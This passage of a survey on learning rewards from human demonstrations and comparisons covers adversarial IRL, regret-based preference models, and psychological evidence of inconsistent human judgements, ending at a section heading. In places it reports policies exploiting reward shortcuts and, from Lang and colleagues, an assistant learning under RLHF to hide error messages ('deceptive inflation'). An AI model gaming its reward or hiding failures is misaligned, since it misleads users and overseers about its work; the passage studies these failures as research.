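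Refitting the discriminator largely prevented this. Once the model's answers became too long, the discriminator began to penalise length, and the average settled near 650 tokens. Leaving length out of the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a frozen discriminator and 84.6% for a refitted one. Leaving it out is simpler, but the designer has to spot the shortcut first, which is harder when the reward is a large neural network with no named features. Refitting also doesn't penalise errors that affect none of the eight features.

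### Demonstrations without the reasoning

Experts usually publish an answer without the reasoning that led to it. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and ordinary SFT on bare answers doesn't train them to do this. Calculating the probability that such a model gives an expert's answer would require summing over every possible train of thought, which is infeasible. Reinforcement learning avoids this sum because the model can generate any reasoning and the reward depends only on the answer.

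*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses adversarial IRL to train a language model from demonstrations alone. In its method, RARO, one model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons and then answers a question. As the critic, it reasons about that answer and the expert's, then picks which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct identification and about 0.5 for a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

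The method was tested on three tasks: arithmetic puzzles in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, general mathematics problems, and poems written to a short prompt. The last row gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published poem used as the demonstration. The other rows give accuracy.

| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Training with a checker |
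|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

On the puzzles, the SFT model scored 40.7% however many tokens it could use to reason. RARO's model scored only 33.1% when limited to 256 tokens but 61.3% with 4,096, because it had learned to try combinations, note that a result was "too high", and try again. Swamy and colleagues said a language model would need this ability to recover from mistakes before it could gain much from practising on its own text.

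For mathematics, the expert's answer is also the correct one, so a critic that can see it is close to an answer key. But Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic without an expert answer to choose among 16 of the model's own attempts in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 57.8% to 68.4%. The critic had evidently learned something about correctness as well as authorship, and it was more useful than PARED's discriminator for choosing among finished answers.

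Poetry is a better test of alignment than the other two tasks because no program can check a poem and humans wrote the demonstrations, which came from the Poetry Foundation's collection. Its results are also the hardest to interpret. GPT-5 wrote the prompts and judged the poems, and it rated a small model's poem above the published one in a quarter of cases, which may reflect GPT-5's judging criteria as much as the quality of the poems. The rewards of the policy and the critic also fluctuated during training on poetry, while they were stable on the other two tasks.

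RARO's policy also exploited shortcuts. Cai and colleagues train the critic partly on the policy's old answers, because otherwise the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to each one once the critic could no longer detect it. Without the old answers, the critic eventually judged every comparison a tie and learning stopped. A smaller model then scored 35.4% on the mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% with the full method and 35.7% with SFT.

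### Have comparisons become unnecessary?

These experiments are good evidence that SFT misses useful information in the demonstrations, particularly when there are few of them or when they omit the reasoning. There is much less evidence that demonstrations can replace human comparisons. Li, Wiliński, Cai and their colleagues tested their methods mainly against others that use the same demonstrations. Where they used DPO, they took the expert's answer as the "preferred" one. None of the three teams trained a rival model on new human comparisons costing the same as the demonstrations, and a company would need that test before it stopped collecting comparisons. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

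Human preferences can also enter by other routes. GPT-5.1 wrote PARED's demonstrations, and OpenAI very probably used human feedback somewhere in its training, so Qwen may have been learning indirectly from human comparisons. Cai and colleagues suggest highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, as an abundant source of demonstrations. But readers select those answers by voting, and a vote is a judgement of quality much like a comparison. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts training methods by the supervision they need, and one class supplements demonstrations with a program that checks the final answer.

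Comparisons may also keep an advantage over demonstrations even if algorithms improve, because people can recognise better answers than they can write. Adversarial training rewards answers that a discriminator can't tell from the expert's, so an explanation of the moon landing that is clearer than the expert's may lose reward for being different.

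## What are people judging when they compare two behaviours?

The logit choice model turns values into choice probabilities, but it doesn't specify what determines the value of a clip or an answer. Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the rewards in each clip, and most later work on RLHF does the same. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this sum the partial return and propose that people instead judge regret, which measures how far each behaviour falls short of the best one available.

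### Partial return and regret

If clips A and B have partial returns R_A and R_B, the usual assumption is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B))).

For regret, let V*(s) be the value of state s to someone who acts as well as possible from there on, and Q*(s, a) the value of taking action a first and acting as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a clip is the total gap between the two:

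regret = Σ_t [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ].

The clip with less regret is the more likely choice:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(regret_B − regret_A))).

If chance plays no part, a clip's regret is V*(start) minus the sum of its partial return and V*(end). Unlike partial return, regret therefore depends on the position where the clip ends.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away.

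| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

A person who judges partial return picks each clip half the time, while a person who judges regret picks the first clip 98% of the time when β is 1. Knox and colleagues also describe a car that is speeding towards a wall when its clip ends, and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return favours the first car, because the crash hasn't happened yet. The two assumptions can also lead to different judgements when luck is involved, since buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

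They agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two finished chatbot answers to the same request meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. Clips of a game, half-finished reasoning and answers in the middle of a conversation do not meet them.

We could use short clips to tell the two corridor rewards apart only if people judged the reward inside each clip. Under either reward, waiting in square 1 has a regret of 0.9 and stepping back from square 2 has a regret of 1.9. People who judge regret would therefore make the same choices under both rewards, and we couldn't learn from those choices how the robot should behave on a slippery floor.

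In an unchanged environment, however, regret is more informative. Adding 2 to the reward for every step would turn the robot's −1 into +1, so its best plan would be never to reach the goal, but partial-return judgements of equally long clips would stay the same. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret judgements, with or without noise, are always enough to identify the best policies, while partial-return judgements may not be.

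### An experiment with a delivery van

To find out which quantity people use, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a van moves around a grid of 100 squares. The van loses 1 or 2 points on most moves, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned these values as sums of money, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 judgements from 50 participants.

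Because the team had set the rewards, it could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but it left much unexplained. The average loss, which is lower when a model gives the recorded choices a higher probability, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%.

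The regret model also needed less data. With training sets of about 18 to 90 judgements, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, and with about 180 or more, both models always did. However, the partial-return model's success depended on extra pairs in which one run finished early, which the team had collected to rule out adding an arbitrary constant to every reward. Without these pairs, the model produced driving worse than random moves.

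*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence from four control groups that were not steered towards either rule. In every group, always picking the clip with less regret matched more of the judgements (56% to 73%) than always picking the clip with the higher partial return (49% to 60%). However, the two teams overlap, and both used small games whose rewards they had taught to the participants. Other researchers have nonetheless adopted the finding, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses regret to generate its simulated human judgements.

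### When an advantage passes for a reward

If people judge regret but a team assumes they judge partial return, the team learns the wrong quantity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learned "reward" is then an estimate of the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is regret with the sign reversed. In the example above, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

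This mistake would be harmless if the estimate were perfect. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential, so the best policies stay the same, and the best action in every state scores 0. Training could even be faster, because each step's score already reflects its later consequences.

Real estimates contain errors, and comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point. Suppose the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, so a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. Stepping back and forth earns 1 point per round trip, so a policy trained on these scores never finishes. If the scores are too low, every loop loses points, and the policy may rush to end a task that it should continue.

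Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on small grids. They compared training a policy on the learned scores with taking the highest-scoring action in each state, which a wrong zero point doesn't affect. In 73 of the 75 runs where the results differed, the difference was in the direction expected from the loops. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task moved the scores closer to the right zero point but did not remove the error.

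The same paper offers a new interpretation of RLHF for chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next answer, as if later turns didn't matter. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage. Suppose the chatbot responds to the request about the moon landing by asking what the child already knows. The question doesn't explain anything yet, but a person who judges regret may prefer it because it leads to a better explanation. The new interpretation changes what the score means but not the training code.

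### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use regret to train a policy without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, CPL, uses the soft Bellman equations, with α as the weight of the entropy bonus. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty of strength α towards a policy that picks every action equally often. By the logit rule, the advantage Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is then α log π*(a | s). Substituting this into the regret formula, with β at 1 and no discounting, gives

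P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[ Σ_A log π(a | s) − Σ_B log π(a | s) ])),

where each sum covers the actions in one clip. Training then fits π to the recorded judgements, as in DPO. If α is 1, and the policy would take the actions in clip A with a combined probability of 0.3 and those in clip B with a combined probability of 0.1, the predicted odds are 3 to 1. The problem of the unknown constant disappears, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. With a reference policy, and clips of one action from the same state, CPL becomes DPO.

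With limited data, many policies fit the judgements equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

The experiments tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program supplying the judgements from estimates of regret. When the policy received the positions of objects directly and each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six. When the policy worked from images, CPL did about as well as a method that first learned a reward, while training 1.6 times faster and using less than a quarter of the parameters.

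A smaller test used 100 or 500 human judgements per dataset, on two simulated robots, one walking and one hopping. On one hopping dataset CPL scored 109, compared with 89 and 87 for two reward-learning methods. On one walking dataset it scored 48, compared with 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking judgements didn't follow regret, because one person had made them all using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the method's success depends on how people make their judgements. CPL is still used, for instance in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), which treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models.

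### Regret in language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret to step-by-step reasoning. They argue that someone reading half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the writer could have done instead. They cite psychological research on mental simulation and counterfactual thinking in support.

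Their method, RePO, changes the definition of regret to V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), where μ is the policy that actually wrote the text. Suppose a step is sound, but the model that wrote it usually blunders later. CPL's regret for this step is zero, because it assumes the best possible continuation. RePO's regret includes the expected blunders. The score for a step is regret with the sign reversed:

α · ( log[ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] − D ).

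The first term is DPO's implicit reward. D is the expected KL divergence between μ and the policy being trained, π, over the rest of the answer. RePO estimates D from the recorded text. A simpler version doesn't use μ's probabilities, which many existing datasets don't include.

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, a method based on a psychological theory of gains and losses. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use AI judges, while GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems.

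| Test | Parameters | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | 1.7 billion | 23.9% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 1.7 billion | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 4 billion | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 1.7 billion | 77.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| MATH, accuracy | 4 billion | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

RePO beat DPO on most tests, but KTO, which doesn't use regret, did about as well as RePO. In another experiment, the team cut the endings off correct solutions and added as many as 30,000 pairs that labelled the cut version as worse. This raised the smaller model's GSM8K accuracy from 72.6% to 77.7% with DPO but made almost no difference with RePO, which suggests that RePO already favoured complete solutions.

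None of this shows that people judge regret, because the training judgements didn't come from people. AI models labelled the general answers, and for mathematics the preferred answer was the correct one. The argument about human judgement still rests on the psychological research and the experiments with games.

### Judging what seems to have happened

Regret also requires a judge to know what the best behaviour would have been. *SP3O* (2026) criticises this assumption and proposes a compromise in which the judge only needs to understand what tends to happen under the policy being shown. In 2024 Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed a related model that doesn't require the judge to assume perfect behaviour after the clip ends. If two people watch the robot walk away from its goal, one may expect it to turn round and the other to keep wandering, so they could judge the clip differently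 even if they want the same thing.

People can also be wrong about what has already happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study judges who see only part of an AI system's behaviour. The judge forms a belief about what happened and chooses by the expected return under that belief. If G is the true return of a run and o_A and o_B are what the judge sees of runs A and B, then

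P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β( E[G | o_A] − E[G | o_B] ))),

where E is the judge's own expectation, which may be mistaken.

In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose leaving the computer untouched is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −5. A user who sees no error message thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The hidden failure then looks worth −1, while a visible one looks worth −5. With β at 1, the user prefers the hidden failure 98% of the time, although the two are equally bad. Ordinary RLHF on such choices would train the assistant to hide errors.

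Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", because the policy makes the judge overestimate its performance. They call the opposite fault "overjustification", where the policy performs worse in order to stop the judge underestimating it, for example by filling the screen with unnecessary logs. They prove that if the true state fully determines what the judge sees, any policy that scores best under RLHF but is not truly best has at least one of these faults. Unlimited data doesn't help, because the reward model is correctly learning how good the behaviour looks to the judge.

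If the company knew the judge's beliefs, it could put them into the formula and try to recover the true return. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the return up to a constant, but in other cases leaves enough ambiguity to permit very bad policies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work on judges' beliefs. A model of those beliefs would have to cover misunderstandings as well as missing information, both of which are separate from the biases and unstable answers that psychologists study.

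### Changing the judge to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to make people's judgements fit the model. In the delivery game, they separately tested showing participants each clip's partial return or regret, teaching them to calculate it, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret they asked which reflected "better decision-making". The table shows how often participants picked the clip that the intended rule favours, without and with each intervention.

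| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Teaching the rule | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing people the numbers is a proof of concept, because it works only when the company already knows the reward. Teaching is more practical, but training in regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because calculating regret tired people out. Participants who learned regret reported more difficulty concentrating. Rewording the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In a version of the game with chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule moved people towards regret instead.

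Closer agreement with a model usually, but not always, led to better learned rewards. Participants who learned to judge by partial return in the original game followed the rule closely, yet the rewards learned from their judgements performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. Except in the experiment that showed participants the numbers, each group had only nine or ten people after exclusions. The team removed 19 of 49 participants from the main teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the first experiment on questions, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

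Steering judges in this way could distort the record of what they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people express their values, but their experiments can't test whether the values themselves stay the same, because the team told participants what to value. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants who learned partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2, while those who learned regret rated theirs at 6.3. The partial return group was following a rule they often thought was wrong, which gives some reason for concern. If a company taught the woman to judge only immediate outcomes, she might reject the chatbot's question about what the child already knows, even though she would prefer to have it. The reward model would then represent her wishes less well while predicting her labels more accurately.

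Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a company could instead collect judgements under both rules and keep them separate. Judgements of partial return would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgements of regret would show that the ticket wasn't worth buying.

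## How do real human judgements depart from the model?

Partial return and regret are rival accounts of what people value in a clip, but both use the logit formula. They therefore assume that each option has a single value for a given person, that this value doesn't depend on how the question is asked or what else is on offer, and that any other variation in the person's choices is random noise. Psychologists have tested these assumptions since at least the 1950s, mostly with gambles and consumer goods. Tests on people's ratings of chatbots are much more recent.

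### Choices that go in a circle

If every option has one value, someone who usually picks A over B and B over C should also usually pick A over C. Psychologists call this weak stochastic transitivity. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky tried to produce violations by offering Harvard students five gambles. Gamble a paid $5 with probability 7/24, gamble e paid $4 with probability 11/24, and the other three lay at equal steps in between. Each gamble's card gave the payoff as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some students to choose by payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles and by probability when comparing a with e.

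He screened 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each then chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them by a statistically significant margin. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Odds multiply along such a chain in the logit model, so this student should have picked a over e 99.7% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time. In a second experiment, 15 selected students chose between imaginary college applicants, and 30.7% of the triples were circular, compared with the 19.9% that random error would have produced in people with transitive preferences.

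Tversky wanted to know whether circular choices can happen, not how common they are. Researchers still dispute his result. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to his statistical analysis, which did not account for participants having different true orders of preference. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit the kind of rule behind Tversky's prediction. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined his data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking.

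A person can produce circular majorities even if their preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose someone ranks three options in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. They pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The logit model can't reproduce these choices either, because it gives each option one fixed value. The dispute therefore matters more for whether people are rational than for whether the logit model describes their choices.

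### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested whether people reveal the same values when they choose between bets as when they price them. They asked 173 students to choose one bet from each of a series of pairs of imaginary bets with similar expected values. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

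Someone who values the safer bet more should choose it and also set a higher selling price for it. But 127 of 173 students set a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The reversals persisted when 14 other students played for real money, and Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found them again among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals, if necessary by explaining how a trader could exploit the reversals to take their points repeatedly. Nine changed at least one answer, and two refused to change any.

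Careless answers can't explain these results. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, but sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, at one rate for choices and another for prices. To fit the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. The reversals also went almost entirely one way, with students choosing the safer bet but putting a higher price on the riskier one in 42.5% of cases, and doing the opposite in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic favour the explanation that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

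Jeon and colleagues allow each kind of feedback its own β, but that wouldn't help here, because a positive β can only stretch or shrink the gap between two options, not reverse their order. A company that asks for scores out of 100 might therefore learn a different ranking of answers from one that asks for comparisons.

### One outcome, two descriptions

The wording of a question can have a similar effect even when the method of answering stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told students about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of them took the certain option,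 although both groups' options had the same outcomes.

The logit model assigns values to outcomes, so it cannot explain this difference. With β at 1, the first group's choices imply that the certain option is worth 0.94 more than the gamble, and the second group's imply that it is worth 1.27 less. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

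A frame can even lead people to choose an option they would reject if they saw it plainly. In another problem, 150 people made two choices side by side, and 73% picked a combination that gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the combination that gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already added up, all chose the better one.

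Labelling instructions also frame the choice. Given the same two answers both times, the woman picked the rocket answer when asked which was better and again when asked which to throw away. In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed how often people judged by partial return just by rewording the question.

### The decoy effect

The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails when two options are nearly identical, as in the example of the two buses. Economists can fix this by letting the noise terms of similar options be correlated. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found a failure of IIA that correlated noise does not fix.

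Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, beers, restaurants and three other kinds of product, each described by two attributes. Suppose one beer is 80 cents cheaper than another but scores 20 points lower for quality. A decoy might cost the same as the cheaper beer and score 10 points lower still, making it clearly worse than that beer but not clearly worse than the more expensive one. Students picked decoys only about 2% of the time, yet adding a decoy made the product that beat it more popular. For instance, 44% chose one of the cars without a decoy and 66% with one. The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without decoys (56% with a decoy, 53% without). The researchers attributed the smaller effect to students repeating their earlier choices.

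In a random utility model, adding an option can't make any existing option more likely to be chosen, because it doesn't raise the value of the others. This condition, called regularity, is weaker than IIA, and most models of choice require it. The decoy effect violates it, because adding a worse version of an option can make people choose the original more often. Reward models trained on isolated pairs avoid the problem, but InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers at once. If the effect carries over from products to text, an answer could rise in such a ranking because the list also contains a worse version of it.

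### Answers without opinions

The experiments so far are compatible with people having preferences that the question distorts. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse cast doubt on whether people have such preferences by comparing their answers to the same political questions at different times. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF data contain real preferences, reports that he found low correlations on several issues. Many people answered almost at random, which suggests that they had no stable opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and the pattern of answers shifts sharply when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option.

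The logit model assumes that people's choices are noisy reflections of values they hold. It can represent a missing opinion only as a tie, with each option chosen half the time, so it can't distinguish someone who has no view of two answers from someone who has read both carefully and finds them equally good. A person without an opinion may not choose evenly either. If they always click on the left-hand answer, their choices are consistent but reflect the layout of the screen.

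Many judgements probably lie between a settled preference and no preference. In 1995 Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whichever considerations seem relevant at the time. This fits the earlier results, because naming a price draws people's attention to the money and a question about deaths draws it to the people who will certainly die.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

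Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two collections of human feedback. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Both use scales that run to 100. The team paired similar requests that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
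|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference between the two scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Median person's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves, because similar pairs are not always identical. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same request, but only 65 also had the same answer, and only 44 of those came from the same chatbot. The task requires people to give different scores to answers that differ in quality, so different scores for different answers are not necessarily contradictions. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. It was 55% in a check on a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs that used the same similarity threshold.

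The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and four of those pairs differ in meaning. For example, one request about cruelty to a cat asks for more graphic detail than the other. The paper's breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, people rated the worse request over 15 points more harmful, which the paper's later analysis counts as correct.

The other three pairs are better evidence, since the two requests in each pair ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of these cases, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 11.6% of all the PluriHarms cases as strongly inconsistent, counting both these large gaps and the cases where people rated the milder request as clearly worse.

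### Four types of response

The clearest cases are the 44 exact repeats in PRISM, where the same person gave the same answer from the same chatbot different scores, 35 points apart on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these repeats into four types and think developers should handle each type differently.

| Type | What lies behind the score | Example | Cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
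| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task demands it | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
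| Measurement artefact | Careless reading or confusion about the task | An answer that only repeats the request: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | An answer that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The greeting is hard to explain as a change of taste, but the proportions in the table are less reliable than the individual examples. The researchers inferred each type from the content, the quality of the answer and the pattern of scores. They called a response a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a reason to have a preference about it. This method made it almost certain that inconsistent scores for greetings, thanks and similar messages would end up in that category, and all 18 did. The sample also excludes every repeat that people scored consistently,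 so it can't show how common any type is in PRISM as a whole.

Repeating a question can't reveal that annotators interpret it differently if each is consistent. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values when it is partly a difference in how they understand the question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find such cases.

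### Does inconsistency change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency matters once a company combines many people's judgements. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme and across random sets of requests. Most people's scores varied less within themes, as one would expect if people had views about those themes. The less consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the other half. The team then simulated panels of five people and labelled a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the label for 18.6% of requests.

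This result is weaker than it sounds because the measure of consistency doesn't use repeated questions. Requests within a theme can differ in severity, so a person who scores a mild one at 10 and a serious one at 90 may count as inconsistent for drawing a sensible distinction. Filtering out such people would remove a more permissive point of view along with any noise. In their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 17 flipped requests when only consistent annotators vote and 11 when only inconsistent ones do, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6% or report how many labels would flip if they halved the pool at random. They did not retrain a reward model, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

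### Would a richer noise model be enough?

A defender of current practice could accept all these findings and still see no need to ask whether the preferences are genuine. Statisticians can give each annotator a separate β, add a term for each item, or allow for some random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this the strongest version of the standard view, and agree that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it is often reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A. But they object that a single noise model does not clearly distinguish a response that contains no information about values from one that is informative as long as the wording stays the same. They also argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction, as they believe the errors in PluriHarms do.

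Two of the reworded pairs show when this matters. For a pair of requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out, as a noise model assumes, and the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor pair, 24% of people gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More ratings of either version would only have measured the effect of its wording more precisely.

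A model with a term for wording could represent the reactor result, so the defender is right that better statistics can help. But researchers could estimate that term only from data in which people rated both versions, and they would need to repeat questions to tell a missing opinion from an evenly balanced one. In the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

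### Length, confidence, flattery and strain

Annotators can also be consistently wrong, in which case repeating a question would make their judgements look more reliable than they are. For example, they may favour longer answers regardless of quality. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers, estimated how style affects the votes. Length was far more strongly associated with votes than the other features they measured, such as headings and lists. This doesn't show that users prefer length itself, since longer answers may also be more useful.

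Tom Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence in a 2023 experiment. They had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones, and annotators noticed fewer factual errors when the tone was assertive. For flattery, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

The effect of an annotator's emotional state on their judgements is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to advice. They present a way to look for this effect but do not measure it. Content moderators and safety labellers do work under such strain, but there is little direct evidence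 about people who compare chatbot answers.

Their arithmetic shows why such an effect would matter if it exists. Suppose 20% of the labels come from people under strain, and strain raises the probability that they pick the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. If people would otherwise pick each answer half the time, the comforting answer wins 53% of comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't bring this back to 50%. Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative than their number suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

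Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study on publicly available models to test whether their measures can detect an unusually comforting style in answers to distressed users. The pilot couldn't show that strained annotators caused this style. To show that, researchers would need to follow individual annotators' choices as their exposure to distressing material increased, using records that companies do not publish.

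## How much damage does a wrong model of the human do?

Any method that infers people's values from their behaviour has to assume something about how they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both what people value and how well they pursue it. Since people depart from the logit model in systematic ways, the practical question is how much harm a wrong assumption does.

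### One policy, three explanations

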